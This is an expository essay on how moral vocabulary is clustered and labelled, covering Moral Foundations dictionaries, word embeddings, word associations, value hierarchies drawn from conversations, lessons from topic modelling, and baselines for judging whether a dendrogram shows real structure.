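Jeremy Frimer and colleagues made the second version, which has 2,103 words. They chose new seed words and used cosine similarities from a word2vec model to refine the lists. This raised the average list length from about 32 words to about 210, according to *Moral Foundations Dictionary 2.0*, a page by the software company Provalis Research. To validate the lists, the team asked more than 1,000 people from 58 countries to write short essays, each about one of the ten virtue and vice categories, and checked whether words from the matching list were more common. Here too the sorting can look arbitrary. "Father" is under authority and "mother" is under care. The Mformer paper's sample puts "allegiance"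 under authority, while the sample in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) puts it under loyalty.

In *The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021) objected that a few experts' word choices may not reflect how ordinary people react to moral content. They recruited people in the United States to read news articles from the winter of 2016–17. For each article, a reader highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect one randomly assigned moral foundation. After filtering, the dataset contained highlights from 510 readers across 991 articles.

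A word's score for a foundation is the number of times readers looking for that foundation highlighted it, divided by the number of times they saw it. If readers looking for care saw "kill" 500 times and highlighted it 400 times, its care score would be 0.8. Each of the 3,270 words in the dictionary has five such scores, plus five for valence, which a sentiment program computed from the highlighted passages. This method scores words by their surroundings, so "pocket" and "drivers" have some of the highest care scores, presumably because they came up in stories about people getting hurt.

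The dictionaries agree less than might be expected given their shared theory. Hopp and colleagues scored the same articles with the second dictionary and their own, and the correlations ranged from 0.62 for the vices of care to 0.16 for the vices of loyalty. Stecker and Hopp compared several measures on 810 party manifestos and found that the choice of measure could reverse the apparent link between a party's ideology and its moral language. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) used the same highlighting platform to build a dictionary for a different theory, morality as cooperation, in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)*.

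### What sorting in advance does

If clusters of dictionary words match the foundations, part of the match may come from how people chose the words. Suppose moral words were spread evenly around a ring, like Schwartz's values, with no groups. A theorist picks five seed words, 72 degrees apart, and keeps only the words within 15 degrees of a seed (a cosine of about 0.97 or more). Any two words on the same list are then at most 30 degrees apart, and words on different lists are at least 42 degrees apart. Average linkage will recover the five lists exactly, with an AMI of 1, because the theorist's selection removed the words between them.

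The second dictionary comes closest to this situation, because clustering its words with word2vec vectors partly recovers the rule that Frimer and colleagues used to select them. The first dictionary has a milder version of the problem, since a thesaurus supplies near-synonyms, which have similar vectors. Hopp and colleagues did not select words by similarity, but they left out articles that contained no words from the first dictionary. Their readers could also highlight text only for the five foundations, so no word could get a high score for a concept outside them, such as honesty.

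All of this makes the test easier for the theory to pass, so a poor match would be more informative than a good one, unless it had a more mundane cause.

### Factor analysis of word vectors

One remedy is to let ordinary people supply the words. Hoover, Horton and Dehghani (2017) tried this in *The Meanings of Morality* and also tested the theory's own structure. They applied factor analysis, the method behind the questionnaire studies, to word vectors learned by a neural network.

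In a questionnaire, each item has one answer per person, and two items correlate if the same people tend to endorse both. The natural way to adapt this to vectors is to treat each word as an item and each of the vector's few hundred entries as a person. The correlation between two words is then the cosine of their vectors after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. A factor found this way is a set of words that people use in similar contexts. It tells us little about whether the same people hold those concerns, so it would be a real finding if the factors matched the questionnaire results, though a mismatch wouldn't refute those results. Factor analysis has an advantage over a tree, because a word like "allegiance" can load on two factors.

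Hoover and colleagues worked in three steps:

1. They checked whether the method could recover a construct from words chosen to exemplify it, and found that robust factors did emerge.
2. They tested whether the factor structure that Moral Foundations Theory proposes shows up in the vectors.
3. They set the theory aside and looked for structure from the bottom up, using free responses from participants.

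They published the work as a one-page conference abstract, and its only stated result is that the representation of moral values in natural language "partially corresponds" to the theory. The abstract has no numbers, doesn't report the second and third steps separately, and doesn't identify which foundations matched. The free responses are the more valuable test, since nobody had sorted those words beforehand, but a partial match of unknown size is weak evidence.

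### Loyalty and betrayal

Even if the foundations were real, clustering might not recover them, because it could separate opposites that belong to the same foundation. Words that share contexts get similar vectors. "Loyalty" and "betrayal" share some contexts, such as sentences about friends, spouses, parties and armies, but "betrayal" also appears near other words for bad conduct, which pulls its vector toward "cruelty" and away from "loyalty".

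A toy model shows when each pull wins. Give every word a vector of length 1 made of a topic part of size $t$ (one direction per foundation), a valence part of size $v$ (positive for virtues, negative for vices) and a remainder unique to the word, with all these directions at right angles. The cosines are then:

| Pair | Example | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same foundation, same valence | loyalty, allegiance | $t^2+v^2$ |
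| Same foundation, opposite valence | loyalty, betrayal | $t^2-v^2$ |
| Different foundation, same valence | loyalty, kindness | $v^2$ |
| Different foundation, opposite valence | loyalty, cruelty | $-v^2$ |

Loyalty is closer to betrayal than to kindness only if topic ($t^2$) counts for more than twice as much as valence ($v^2$), because valence makes opposites less similar and unrelated virtues more similar. If $t^2=0.5$, raising $v^2$ from 0.2 to 0.3 makes loyalty closer to kindness than to betrayal.

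Now take eight words, and suppose that the theory's two groups are real, so that loyalty words somewhat resemble authority words and care words somewhat resemble fairness words. The two cases give these trees:

```
Opposites together              Split by valence

├── binding                     ├── virtues
│   ├── loyalty, betrayal       │   ├── loyalty, obedience
│   └── obedience, rebellion    │   └── kindness, fairness
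└── individualizing             └── vices
    ├── kindness, cruelty           ├── betrayal, rebellion
    └── fairness, cheating          └── cruelty, cheating
```

Both trees contain the individualizing and binding groups, but in the right tree they appear twice, one level down. Cutting each tree into two clusters gives an AMI with the theory's groups of 1 for the left tree and −0.13, slightly worse than chance, for the right. Cutting each into four gives 0.53 for both. A researcher who reported only the two-cluster score for the right tree would conclude that the theory had failed, even though the vectors contain the structure it predicts.

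The clustering is messiest when some opposites pair up and others don't. Once loyalty and betrayal have merged, their valences cancel, and in the toy model the average cosine between kindness and the new pair is zero. If kindness hasn't already merged with cruelty, which branch it joins depends on noise.

In real embeddings, some opposites seem to share a cluster while others don't. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (Korun, 2026) sorted the input embeddings of 11 older language models into 40 clusters each and looked up 231 pairs of opposites. Pairs that shared a cluster had cosine similarities of about 0.65 to 0.75, and pairs in different clusters had similarities of about 0.40 to 0.50. In BERT, one of the 11 models, the average similarity between any two words is 0.42, so opposites in the lower range may be hardly more alike there than random words. The pairs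 were general vocabulary, so moral opposites may not divide in the same proportions.

Newer embeddings of whole texts still have this problem. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls it "negation blindness" and points out that standard definitions of text similarity are mainly about topic.

Several methods can separate antonyms from synonyms, but they use outside information. Counter-fitting needs a list of antonyms. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (2016) reports vectors that make the distinction with an average precision of 0.66 to 0.76, and describes earlier methods that relied on thesauruses. However, *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) found that modern word embeddings already contain enough information to tell synonyms from antonyms. This is consistent with valence being a contrast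 that is present in the embeddings but not always dominant.

In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) used word vectors from different periods to trace attitudes to slavery and democracy over centuries. They chose to build the valence-first tree into their method, determining first whether a concept was morally relevant, then whether it was right or wrong, and then which foundation it fell under.

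If the only question is whether words group by foundation, the simplest fix is probably to cluster the virtues and the vices separately. Two trees with the same arrangement would be decent evidence of grouping by foundation, since valence couldn't have produced either tree.

### Axes through the dictionary

Researchers can also use opposites to build an axis for each foundation, subtracting the mean vector of the vice words from the mean vector of the virtue words. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses such axes, built from word2vec vectors and the extended dictionary, to score the one-sentence justifications that language models give for their answers. The score averages the squared cosine between each word and the axis, after subtracting a baseline. Squaring removes the sign, so sentences about cruelty and sentences about kindness can both score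 high on care.

A plain average weights "murder" and "slap" equally. A *vec-tionary* instead fits the axis to the scores in the extended dictionary. Each word's target $s_i$ is its score for the foundation, negated if its valence is negative. "Kill", with the care score of 0.8 from the earlier example, would have a target of −0.8. An optimizer then searches for the vector $m$ of length 1 that brings $\cos(w_i,m)$ as close as possible to $s_i$ across all 3,270 words. The fitted axis can score any word that has a vector, even one outside the dictionary. For a whole text, the average absolute cosine measures how strongly the foundation is present, the average signed cosine measures whether virtue or vice prevails, and the variance of the cosines measures how far the text mixes the two.

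This method is a good way to measure something the user has already defined, but it is weak evidence that the foundations are separate, because any two lists of words will produce an axis. Subtracting vices from virtues also cancels whatever they share. Loyalty and betrayal share a topic, so the subtraction removes information that would help distinguish their foundation from the others. In the toy model above, the topic cancels completely and every foundation's axis points along valence.

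The invented cosines for kindness, cruelty, fairness and cheating in the first section give a less extreme example. The care axis is kindness minus cruelty, and the fairness axis is fairness minus cheating. The two axes have a cosine of 0.92 in the data where valence dominates. The cosine is still 0.82 in the data where topic dominates, even though the tree there cleanly separates care from fairness. A study that uses five moral axes should report the cosines between them, because all five may be measuring general goodness. Fitting the axis to dictionary scores doesn't rule this out, since a general sentiment program supplied the signs for all five foundations.

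### Just, right and good

Some of the most important moral words are poorly suited to clustering because they also have nonmoral senses. "Right" can mean correct, an entitlement, a direction or a political side. "Good" can describe a deed or a sandwich, and as a noun it can mean merchandise. A static word vector is roughly an average of a word's senses, weighted by how common each one is. If nine in ten uses of "just" are the adverb, as in "just now", and the adverb's vector is at right angles to the moral adjective's, the combined vector has a cosine of only 0.11 with the moral sense. In a dendrogram, "just" would probably end up beside "only" if that word were in the list, and on a branch by itself otherwise.

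The dictionaries mostly don't separate a word's different senses. The first two give each word a fixed category regardless of context. The extended dictionary scores words using passages in which they appear, but then combines the results into one set of scores per word. Hidden states can separate the senses, but they require choosing a sentence for each word, and that choice also affects the vector.

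People have the same trouble when they see a word on its own. In the word-association data discussed next, "kind" made people think of "type" and "sort" as well as "happy" and "person". A language model's distinctive answers were "nurturing", "soft", "charitable" and "warmth".

### What people and a model associate with moral words

Word associations come closer than questionnaires to showing how moral words are connected in people's minds. In *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations*, Xiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used an existing dataset in which about 90,000 English speakers gave the first words that came to mind for more than 12,000 cue words. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, the same cues 100 times each, and tuned its sampling temperature to make its answers about as varied and stable as people's.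 Llama's most frequent answer to a moral cue was nearly always one that people had also given, as were just under 80% of its ten most frequent answers. The nearest neighbours in word2vec matched people's answers noticeably less often.

Xiang and colleagues turned each set of answers into a network and let moral scores spread through it. They gave 626 words from the second dictionary a score of 1 or −1 on the relevant foundations and everything else 0. They then updated all the scores repeatedly:

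$$F_{t+1}=\alpha S F_t+(1-\alpha)F_0$$

$F_0$ holds the starting scores, $S$ the strengths of the associations, and $\alpha$ sets how much a word takes from its neighbours. To see how well this worked, they correlated the results with the extended dictionary, leaving out the starting scores:

| Foundation | Network from people | Network from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Sanctity | 0.39 | 0.44 |
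| Fairness | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Loyalty | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| All | 0.28 | 0.29 |

The model's associations predict the human-made dictionary slightly better than people's own associations do. Xiang and colleagues suspect this is because the dictionary and the model both come from text, while people also draw on what they have seen and felt. The lists of the most negative words fit that explanation. People's list includes "disgusting", "vomit", "dirty" and "pain", while Llama's includes "betrayal", "prejudice", "cheating" and "discrimination". When responding to the 50 most negative fairness words, people gave concrete answers 24% of the time, compared with 12% for Llama. The most positive words were much more alike and heavily religious, and both lists included "church", "religion" and "priest".

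A small model reproduces many of the links between moral words, but different vices stand out. The study can't show whether the words fall into foundations, because the researchers supplied the foundations and checked the result against another dictionary based on the same theory.

Xiang and colleagues observed that both people and Llama often answered virtue words with synonyms or antonyms. A tree that pairs loyalty with betrayal may therefore partly reflect how people associate words, and not just how vectors are learned. These links between opposites also distort the scoring method. The associations in $S$ are never negative, so a virtue passes some of its positive score to its opposite. "Equality" was one of Llama's distinctive answers to "discrimination", which would have made the score for "discrimination" slightly too positive.

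### Values taken from conversations

*Values in the Wild*, the Anthropic study introduced at the start, avoids dictionaries altogether. Huang and colleagues began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. The hierarchy came from a mixture of clustering, language-model judgment and human choice:

| Step | Done by |
|---|---|
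| Describe the values in each conversation in one to four words | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Fix the number of levels (four) and of top-level clusters (five) | The researchers |
| Embed the labels and group them into neighbourhoods | A sentence-embedding model and k-means |
| Write candidate parent categories and remove duplicates | A language model |
| Assign each cluster to its most suitable parent | Probably a language model |
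| Rename each parent to fit what it now contains | A language model |
| Review every cluster and rewrite poor names | The researchers |

The fifth row is a guess, because the paper says only that the procedure used random sampling to avoid bias from the order of the options. That precaution makes most sense if a model was choosing from a list. In any case, k-means only produces candidate groups, and the later assignment step determines which values are grouped together. The published tree is therefore not a dendrogram, and its branches don't correspond to distances between vectors.

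A formula sets the target number of clusters at each level, where $L$ is the number of levels:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}}=\left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

The formula gives about 380 clusters, then 44, then 5. The first two are well above the 266 and 26 in the published hierarchy, perhaps because the model removed so many duplicates. The formula doesn't depend on how the values are distributed.

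In a check of 80 conversations, human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8% of the time, but this tested only the extraction, not the hierarchy. The values also extend beyond morality, with practical and epistemic values, such as efficiency and analytical rigour, making up more than half of all value expressions. Autonomy appears in several forms, including "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy". Huang and colleagues see this as a strength because it keeps the context that a single vector for "autonomy" would blur.

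Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, applied the same procedure to 2,288 values that GPT-4o extracted from 5,728 dilemmas on Reddit. They asked for four top-level clusters and got Exploration & Growth, Security & Stability, Achievement & Impact, and Benevolence & Connection. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they tested the hierarchy itself. Two authors independently sorted 458 of the values into the four categories and agreed on 423. The hierarchy's categories matched theirs for 96.7% of those 423 values.

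That result strongly supports the assignments, but the two authors had to use the four categories they were given. They might have sorted the values just as consistently into five or six.

The four categories also closely resemble the four broad groups in Schwartz's theory (openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence). Everyday dilemmas may have the structure Schwartz described, or the resemblance may come from GPT-4o, which named the clusters and was almost certainly trained on text about his theory. Asking people to group the values without showing them any category names would help distinguish these explanations.

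## What topic models taught the humanities about reading clusters

Historians and literary scholars were naming clusters of words years before anyone clustered a language model's values. They used *topic models*, programs that group words that tend to appear in the same documents within a large collection. They then read the top few words of each group and gave it a name, such as "war" or "family life". Humanists and computer scientists later tested this practice, and their findings apply almost directly to clusters of moral words.

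### What a topic is

The most widely used topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues published in 2003. A *topic* in LDA is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. The probability of finding word $w$ at any given place in document $d$ is

$$P(w\mid d)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{d,k}\,\beta_{k,w}$$

where $K$ is the number of topics (chosen by the researcher), $\theta_{d,k}$ is the share of topic $k$ in the document, and $\beta_{k,w}$ is the probability of the word within that topic. A sermon might be 70% a topic in which "God", "sin" and "grace" are likely and 30% a topic in which "father", "son" and "home" are. One common way to fit the model, Gibbs sampling, starts by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words again and again, reassigning each one at random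 but favouring topics that are already common in that document and already contain that word often. Words that share documents gradually collect in the same topics. A word can belong to several topics at once, so "duty" can be prominent both in one about soldiers and in one about customs and taxes.

### Spotting the intruder

Developers used to judge a topic model by how well it predicted the words of documents it had not been trained on. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) compared that measure with human judgment. They fitted LDA and two related models, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. To test a topic, they took its five most probable words and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in this topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. Eight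 online workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one they thought didn't belong. The topic's score was the share who picked the intruder.

Many topics did well, such as one with "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", but seven of the eight workers picked "taxis" as the word that didn't belong.

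Surprisingly, models that predicted text better tended to get lower human scores. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to appear together more often than others, usually predicted new text best, but readers scored its topics lowest. Chang and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because its intruders sometimes came from a closely related topic. Moral clusters would have the same problem, since nearly all of them are related. Scores also tended to be lower when a topic's words had many senses in WordNet (a correlation of −0.235), so clusters containing "right", "good" and "just" may also score poorly.

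Human tests are slow and expensive, so developers moved to automatic *coherence* scores. The usual one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

If "duty" and "honour" each occur in 1% of ten-word windows and both occur in 0.1%, they appear together ten times as often as they would by chance, and their NPMI is 1/3. A topic's score combines the scores for all pairs of its top words.

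Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, reviewed 40 papers introducing neural topic models. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none had systematically tested this with people. They then compared LDA with two neural models, using at least 15 raters per topic. One neural model clearly scored best on NPMI, an automatic measure of coherence. People found intruder words more easily in that model's topics but rated LDA's topics higher for how well the words went together. Depending on the score and the task, 19% to 48% of the significant differences in automatic scores corresponded to no real difference in human judgment.

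Hoyle and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for doubt. Earlier work showed that some word embeddings are, in effect, compressed tables of pointwise mutual information. A topic model that uses such embeddings can therefore get good NPMI scores without explaining much about the documents. Likewise, if moral word vectors and the coherence score for their clusters both come from co-occurrence, a high score is close to guaranteed.

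The human test has a limitation too, because a low score may mean that the raters don't know the texts. One LDA topic in the study included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". Only 23% of raters found its intruder, compared with the 17% expected from guessing among six words. But the topic was real, because these are the words of the newspaper's property listings. Most people might also miss the intruder in a cluster containing "maxim", "lying", "promise" and "universal", while the cluster might seem obvious to anyone who has read Kant.

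### Ships on a map

Top words can also make a bad topic look good. This is hard to see with language because nobody can take in thousands of word probabilities at once. In *Words Alone* (2012), the historian Benjamin Schmidt ran LDA on nineteenth-century American ships' logs instead, so that he could plot a whole topic on a map. He treated each voyage as a "text" and each day's position, to a tenth of a degree, as a "word". The logs contained about 600,000 such words in 11,000 texts.

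With 25 topics the results were good, and several topics matched known whaling grounds. With nine topics, one combined whaling in the Pacific with the route between the eastern United States and England. Seven of its ten most frequent points lay on the Atlantic route and none in the whaling grounds. A scholar reading only those ten points would have labeled the topic "transatlantic shipping" and missed the whaling. Another topic seemed to be about the Gulf of Mexico, judging by its top ten points, but it stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro.

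Schmidt adds that if he had noticed both halves of the mixed topic without a map, he could have made up a story connecting Atlantic trade and Pacific whaling. It would probably have sounded reasonable, since most things are connected somehow. He calls this an extreme test, and LDA should do better on language, for which it was designed. But the failure doesn't depend on anything peculiar to ships. The top ten items can all come from one half of a cluster, and a label based on them will then leave out the other half.

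Sculley and Pasanek (2008), a computer scientist and a literary scholar, thought in *Meaning and Mining* that tacit assumptions might be most damaging in collaborations like theirs, because each side knows so little about the other's goals and practice. They were especially worried that a humanist can interpret almost any result, and they wanted researchers to keep the computed result clearly separate from its interpretation. Clustering moral words tacitly assumes that cosine similarity measures moral relatedness, that each word belongs in one group, and that the list of words is a fair sample of the domain. A philosopher might reject all three assumptions, but readers can't see them in a finished dendrogram.

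### Duty, allegiance, honour, obedience

Suppose a clustering program groups "duty", "allegiance", "honour" and "obedience". A researcher who knows Moral Foundations Theory may call the cluster "binding virtues". An intruder test, in which raters try to pick out a word added from outside the cluster, can check part of this claim. Raters choose from five words, so a guess is right 20% of the time. If eight raters all guess, at least four will find the intruder about 6% of the time, and at least five will about 1% of the time. If a study tests 50 clusters, accepts those where at least four of eight raters find the intruder, and the raters guess every time, about three clusters will be expected to pass by luck.

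The choice of intruder matters more than the number of raters:

| Intruder | How a rater could spot it | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| sandwich | It has nothing to do with conduct | The four words are about conduct |
| betrayal | It is the only vice | The four words are all terms of praise |
| kindness | It concerns care, but it is also the only word that did not come into English through French | Either a shared subject or a shared style |
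| compassion | It concerns care, and it matches the others in valence and style | The four words share something narrower than being virtues |
| loyalty | If the label is right, there is no good way to spot it | The label is probably wrong |

"Compassion" is the most useful test, and "loyalty" is a good control. A researcher who used only words like "sandwich" could get near-perfect scores for almost any set of virtues.

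Even a good result with "compassion" wouldn't settle the name. At least four labels fit the cluster, and they can be told apart by the other words they predict:

| Label | Other words it predicts |
|---|---|
| Binding virtues | piety, chastity, patriotism |
| What subordinates owe | deference, service, humility |
| Military life | courage, rank, regiment |
| The language of oaths | swear, solemn, witness |

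The last label is plausible. The traditional Scout promise contains "honour", "duty" and "obey", and a collection full of oaths and pledges would group the four words regardless of anyone's moral views. The researcher should write down each label's predictions before looking at the rest of the cluster. Finding "swear" and "solemn" there would not support the theory of binding virtues. This tests the label against members of the cluster that did not inspire it, as Schmidt's map also made possible.

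Readers can also easily label a set of words that no program grouped. For example, "mercy", "honesty", "courage" and "chastity" come from four different moral categories (care, fairness, heroism and purity, respectively), yet "chivalry" describes them rather well. A reader who saw them together in a dendrogram might well be impressed that the clustering had recovered the knightly virtues.

Researchers can measure how much of the meaning readers supply by mixing real clusters with arbitrary sets of words and asking people to label them all without knowing which is which. A second group sees only the labels and some words held back from each set, and tries to match each label to its words. If the labels of real clusters are no easier to match than those of arbitrary sets, the readers supplied the meaning.

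*The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis* (2022) describes the normal way of interpreting topics as "eyeballing", a quick and mostly unsystematic look at the top words. In *Topic models do not model topics*, Shadrova (2021) argues that analysts construct themes and can't extract them from word co-occurrence. That seems right about a cluster's name but too strong about its contents. Which words appear in the same documents is a fact about the texts, and if a label correctly predicts further members of the cluster, we have learned something about those texts.

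### Dropping documents

A cluster with a good label may still disappear when the texts change slightly. Da (2019) made this point in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, the best-known attack on the field. She accused its practitioners of technical errors, logical fallacies and conceptual flaws, and mainly argued that their findings are either obvious or not robust. One of her targets was a topic model of literary scholarship by Andrew Goldstone and Ted Underwood. She refitted a model after removing 1% of the documents and got different, often incoherent topics.

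Schmidt replied in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique* (2019) that this wasn't a replication, because Da had used different software with a different fitting method. He also found no sign that she had tuned its settings, so the missing documents might not explain the difference. He accused her of feeding the model the wrong kind of word counts too, but withdrew this when Goldstone pointed to a setting in her code. *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?* (2022) supports his point about software. It found that LDA fitted by Gibbs sampling, the method Goldstone and Underwood used, was significantly more stable than newer neural models.

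Goldstone and Underwood each built several topic models of a leading literary journal for *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us*, working independently with different software and different numbers of topics. Their results partly agreed. They compared two such models to the same picture cut into 100 or 150 jigsaw pieces, where no two pieces match but the picture is the same. That comparison supports claims about the whole picture, such as a broad change in what critics wrote about, but not the claim that moral vocabulary divides into individualizing and binding groups, because that claim is about where the boundaries between groups fall.

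Da's critics mostly stayed unconvinced. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, answered that mistakes in particular studies don't make the approach futile. Underwood (2020), in *Critical Response II. The Theoretical Divide Driving Debates about Computation*, wrote that only one of the eight scholars in a forum on the article accepted her quantitative argument. In a later reply, Da said she had wanted to show how technical language borrowed from other disciplines can hide fallacies and excuse a lack of substance. Her topic-model test was poor, but its basic idea of changing the documents a little and seeing what survives is sound.

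Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, had run a much better version on static word vectors. They trained four kinds of embedding, 50 times per setting, on each of six collections of court opinions, newspaper articles and Reddit posts. In the *bootstrap* setting, each run used a random sample of the documents, drawn with replacement and as large as the original collection. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the documents on average and repeats some of the others.

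The nearest neighbours of a word could change completely from one run to the next. In 9,729 opinions from a US appeals court, the ten nearest neighbours of "pregnancy" included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus" in one run, "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday" in another, and "abdomen", "stepfather" and "grandmother" in a third. The first and third runs shared none of their ten words. A legal scholar with only one run could have written a confident article about how judges think of pregnancy, with conclusions that depended on the run.

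Smaller collections and longer documents made the variation worse. Antoniak and Mimno got stable results in every case they tested by averaging the similarities over many bootstrap samples, and they recommend doing this routinely. They cite Ryan Heuser's study of virtue words in eighteenth-century English, a period for which researchers are limited to the books that already exist. The natural equivalent for a tree of moral words is to build one tree per bootstrap sample and report how often each pair of words shares a branch. Readers could then see if, for example, "honour" joins "duty" in 95% of the trees but "mercy" joins "kindness" in only 40%.

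Stable structure isn't necessarily correct, though. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) fitted LDA to artificial texts generated from known topics and found that a topic's top words could stay the same from run to run while the full distributions differed. A clustering program can also repeat the same error. If the values in Schwartz's ring were slightly unevenly spaced, the program might break the ring at the widest gap every time.

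### From topics to embeddings

Many researchers now use topic models that start from embeddings. *A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) describes the usual steps in BERTopic, a popular example. A language model turns each document into a vector, with 384 entries by default. UMAP reduces the number of dimensions. A clustering program called HDBSCAN then looks for regions where the points are dense. Only after that does BERTopic choose words to describe each cluster, by giving word $t$ in cluster $c$ the weight

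$$W_{t,c}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{A}{f_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is how often the word occurs in the cluster, $f_t$ is how often it occurs in all clusters together, and $A$ is the average number of words per cluster. The formula favours words that are common in this cluster and rare elsewhere.

Some of the old criticisms of topic models apply less to clusters of language model embeddings. A language model's vectors can distinguish a soldier who betrays a king from a king who betrays a soldier, which LDA can't do because it ignores word order. HDBSCAN doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, though its other settings affect that number, and it can leave out items that don't fit well in any cluster. The instability that Antoniak and Mimno found should also be smaller for a model trained on an enormous collection, where any one document has little effect. But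 a downloaded model gives the same vectors every time only because it was trained once, and most researchers can't retrain it on resampled text to test its stability. They can instead resample the words or sentences they cluster and repeat the analysis with several models.

The later steps also introduce instability. *TriTopic* (2026) reports that when only the random seed changes, standard methods produce clusterings that agree only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of about 0.72. This index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper proposes a rival method, so a low figure helps its case, but other researchers can easily check the result by running their own clustering with a few different seeds.

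The problem with top words is arguably worse in BERTopic than in LDA. An LDA topic is a ranked list of words, and the top words are the start of that list. BERTopic chooses the words after it has formed the clusters, so they may not show why the documents were grouped together. Suppose the language model places homesick letters from soldiers together because of their sad tone. The cluster's most distinctive words might be "regiment", "sergeant" and "duty", and a reader would conclude that it is about military duty. Reading some of the documents guards against this mistake. *Beyond Standardization*, a 2025 review of how social scientists validate topic models, found no agreed procedure and recommends more qualitative checks of this kind, with detailed reporting.

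Readers also supply the labels for embedding clusters, but the reader is now often a language model. GPT-4o named the four value categories that Chen and colleagues found in Reddit dilemmas, and a language model asked for a category name will nearly always produce one. Researchers could easily test this by mixing a few arbitrary word sets, like the four "knightly" virtues above, with the real clusters and counting how often the model labels the words as having nothing in common.

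## How much structure appears in data that has none

Clustering programs, like the readers who label their output, return an answer even for arbitrary input, so both need to be tested on it. A tree of moral words is evidence of structure only if random vectors, shuffled labels or unrelated words would not produce an equally good tree.

### A tree from eight points

Put eight points on a line at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 8. They form no groups, since all neighbours are the same distance apart. Ward's method, if it settles ties from the left, still builds a tidy hierarchy from them (the numbers on the branches are merge heights):

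```
1 ──┐1
2 ──┴────┐
         │8
3 ──┐1   │
4 ──┴────┴──────────────┐
                        │64
5 ──┐1                  │
6 ──┴────┐              │
         │8             │
7 ──┐1   │              │
8 ──┴────┴──────────────┘
```

Cutting this tree into two clusters gives a silhouette score of 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 in scikit-learn's flower example. If the points were eight wrongs of steadily increasing severity, the fourth and fifth would be as close as any other neighbours. The cut would still separate them, and a researcher could report a deep division between minor and serious wrongs.

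Clustering random vectors in many dimensions produces a tree whose merges all occur at similar heights. Two random vectors of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's vectors, have a cosine that averages zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2048}\approx0.022$, so all the squared distances are close to 2. Among 50 such vectors, the most similar pair typically has a cosine of about 0.07, so Ward's method makes its first merge at a height of about 1.86, and the average height of all 49 merges is about 2. The tree is still complete, but on an axis that starts at zero the merges crowd together at the far end. Readers can't see this warning sign if a published dendrogram has no height scale. Projecting the vectors to two dimensions before clustering removes the sign altogether, because random points in a plane do have near and distant neighbours.

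### Islands and arcs

UMAP can show clumps in random data because it links every point to its nearest neighbour at full strength, however dissimilar the two are. In the same set of 50 random vectors, the nearest neighbour has a cosine of only about 0.05, yet UMAP can pull the points into clumps when the number of neighbours, $k$, is small. t-SNE also rescales distances around each point, and it can show clumps in random data when its perplexity, which sets the effective number of neighbours, is low.

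Both methods mainly preserve which points are close neighbours, so the distances between clusters are unreliable even when the clusters are real. A map that places care near fairness and far from authority is therefore weak evidence that care and fairness form an individualizing group.

PCA doesn't stretch the space like this, but it can bend a line into an arc. Suppose a set of acts runs smoothly from admirable to monstrous, and each act resembles only those near it on the scale. For an act at position $s$, from 0 at one end to 1 at the other, the first two components are roughly

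$$x=\cos(\pi s),\qquad y=\cos(2\pi s)=2x^2-1$$

The points on the plot form a parabola. The second axis separates the acts at both extremes from those in the middle. A researcher might name this axis "moral intensity" and treat it as independent of the first axis, although the acts vary along only one scale.

The share of variance that a component explains also needs a baseline. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) supply one in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*. They built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the hidden states of Llama models. If the axes were all at right angles, each component would explain 1/32, or 3.1%, of the variance, and three would explain about 9%. The first three components explained more than 45% in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter model.

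### Testing whether a tree fits

The *cophenetic correlation* compares a tree with the distances that produced it. It takes the height at which each pair of items first shares a cluster, then correlates these heights with the original distances. The eight points on a line score 0.69 with average linkage. Small datasets score well easily, because eight items have only 28 distances and the tree has seven heights to fit to them. Even a tree whose shape was chosen in advance would score around 0.47 on random distances, and clustering fits the shape to the data as well.

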